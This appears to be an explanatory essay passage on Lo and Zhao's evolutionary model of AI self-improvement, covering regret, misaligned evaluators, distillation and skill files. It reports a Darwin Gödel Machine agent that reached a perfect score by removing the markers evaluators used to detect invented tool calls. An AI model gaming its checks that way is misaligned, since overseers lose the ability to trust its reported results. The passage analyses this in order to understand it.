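Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of improving a model or agent as a generation and the modified versions as offspring. Only some of their results depend on reproduction, including the result that the best behaviour is f = p. Suppose one repair fixes 70% of the shop's bugs, another fixes the remaining 30%, and the agent can try only one and can't tell the bugs apart. It should always choose the first, which succeeds 70% of the time. Matching the probabilities, by choosing the first repair 70% of the time and the second 30%, would succeed only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A lineage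 has to hedge because one bad generation can end it, but a failed repair only leaves the shop with a bug still to fix.

The results for learning and search do not depend on reproduction. Each cycle multiplies the remaining gap by (1 − λ)(1 − ρU*). This holds even in a population with no adapted members, where selection alone could achieve nothing because the model has no mutation. But Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant and every lesson moves towards the target, and that an outside evaluator can tell which variant is closest. They also keep the abilities to learn and search fixed, so the model omits the possibility that a better system becomes better at improving itself.

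If the target is wrong, extra search only reaches it sooner. Lo and Zhao illustrate this danger with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that modify their own code. One of its agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect invented tool calls. In the model, the population eventually recovers because the lineage that was right from the start ignores the evaluator and leaves more offspring. If the best behaviour is 0.7 and the evaluator rewards 0.65, the remaining regret halves only about once every 60 generations in the long run. A single skill library has no such lineage to replace it. If the shop's tests reward the wrong thing, the correction has to come from outside the tests, for instance from a reviewer or customer complaints.

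### How one model version inherits from another

Lo and Zhao use one number, λ, for both learning and passing on what was learned. For actual models, passing it on is a separate process that developers control. They may continue training an existing model, so the successor starts with its weights. They may also train a new model on text an older one wrote, or on records of its successful work.

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Given the same text, both models assign a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the gap is relative entropy, the same quantity as growth regret. If the teacher gives two possible words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5, the gap is again 0.082 nats. Developers who can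 see the teacher's text but not its probabilities train the student on that text.

This is heredity in Lewontin's sense, since the teacher causes the student to resemble it. But unlike a child, who inherits genes and has to learn its parents' skills anew, a student model receives skills and may differ from its teacher in size and design. It can also learn from many teachers at once, including a rival company's model and millions of human writers. Developers decide what to include and can leave out any of a teacher's bad habits they notice. These differences don't prevent accumulation, but they make a family tree of models a poor guide to where their abilities came from.

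Training also differs from keeping a notebook. The shop's agent can use a note as soon as someone saves it, whereas it must wait for the next round of training to gain an ability that way. What it learns in training takes up no space in the context window and remains after someone deletes the file. But people can't read it, check who wrote it or remove it cleanly, as they could with a notebook entry. Training may also blur exact details that a file would keep word for word.

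Material stored outside a model can end up in a later model's weights. If the shop publishes its payment skill and a developer includes it in the training data for a new model, that model may be able to add payment methods without the file. But the shop can't tell by looking at the new model whether the procedure came from its own file, from thousands of similar ones or from an older model's output. It can only test whether the agent still adds a payment method correctly without the skill.
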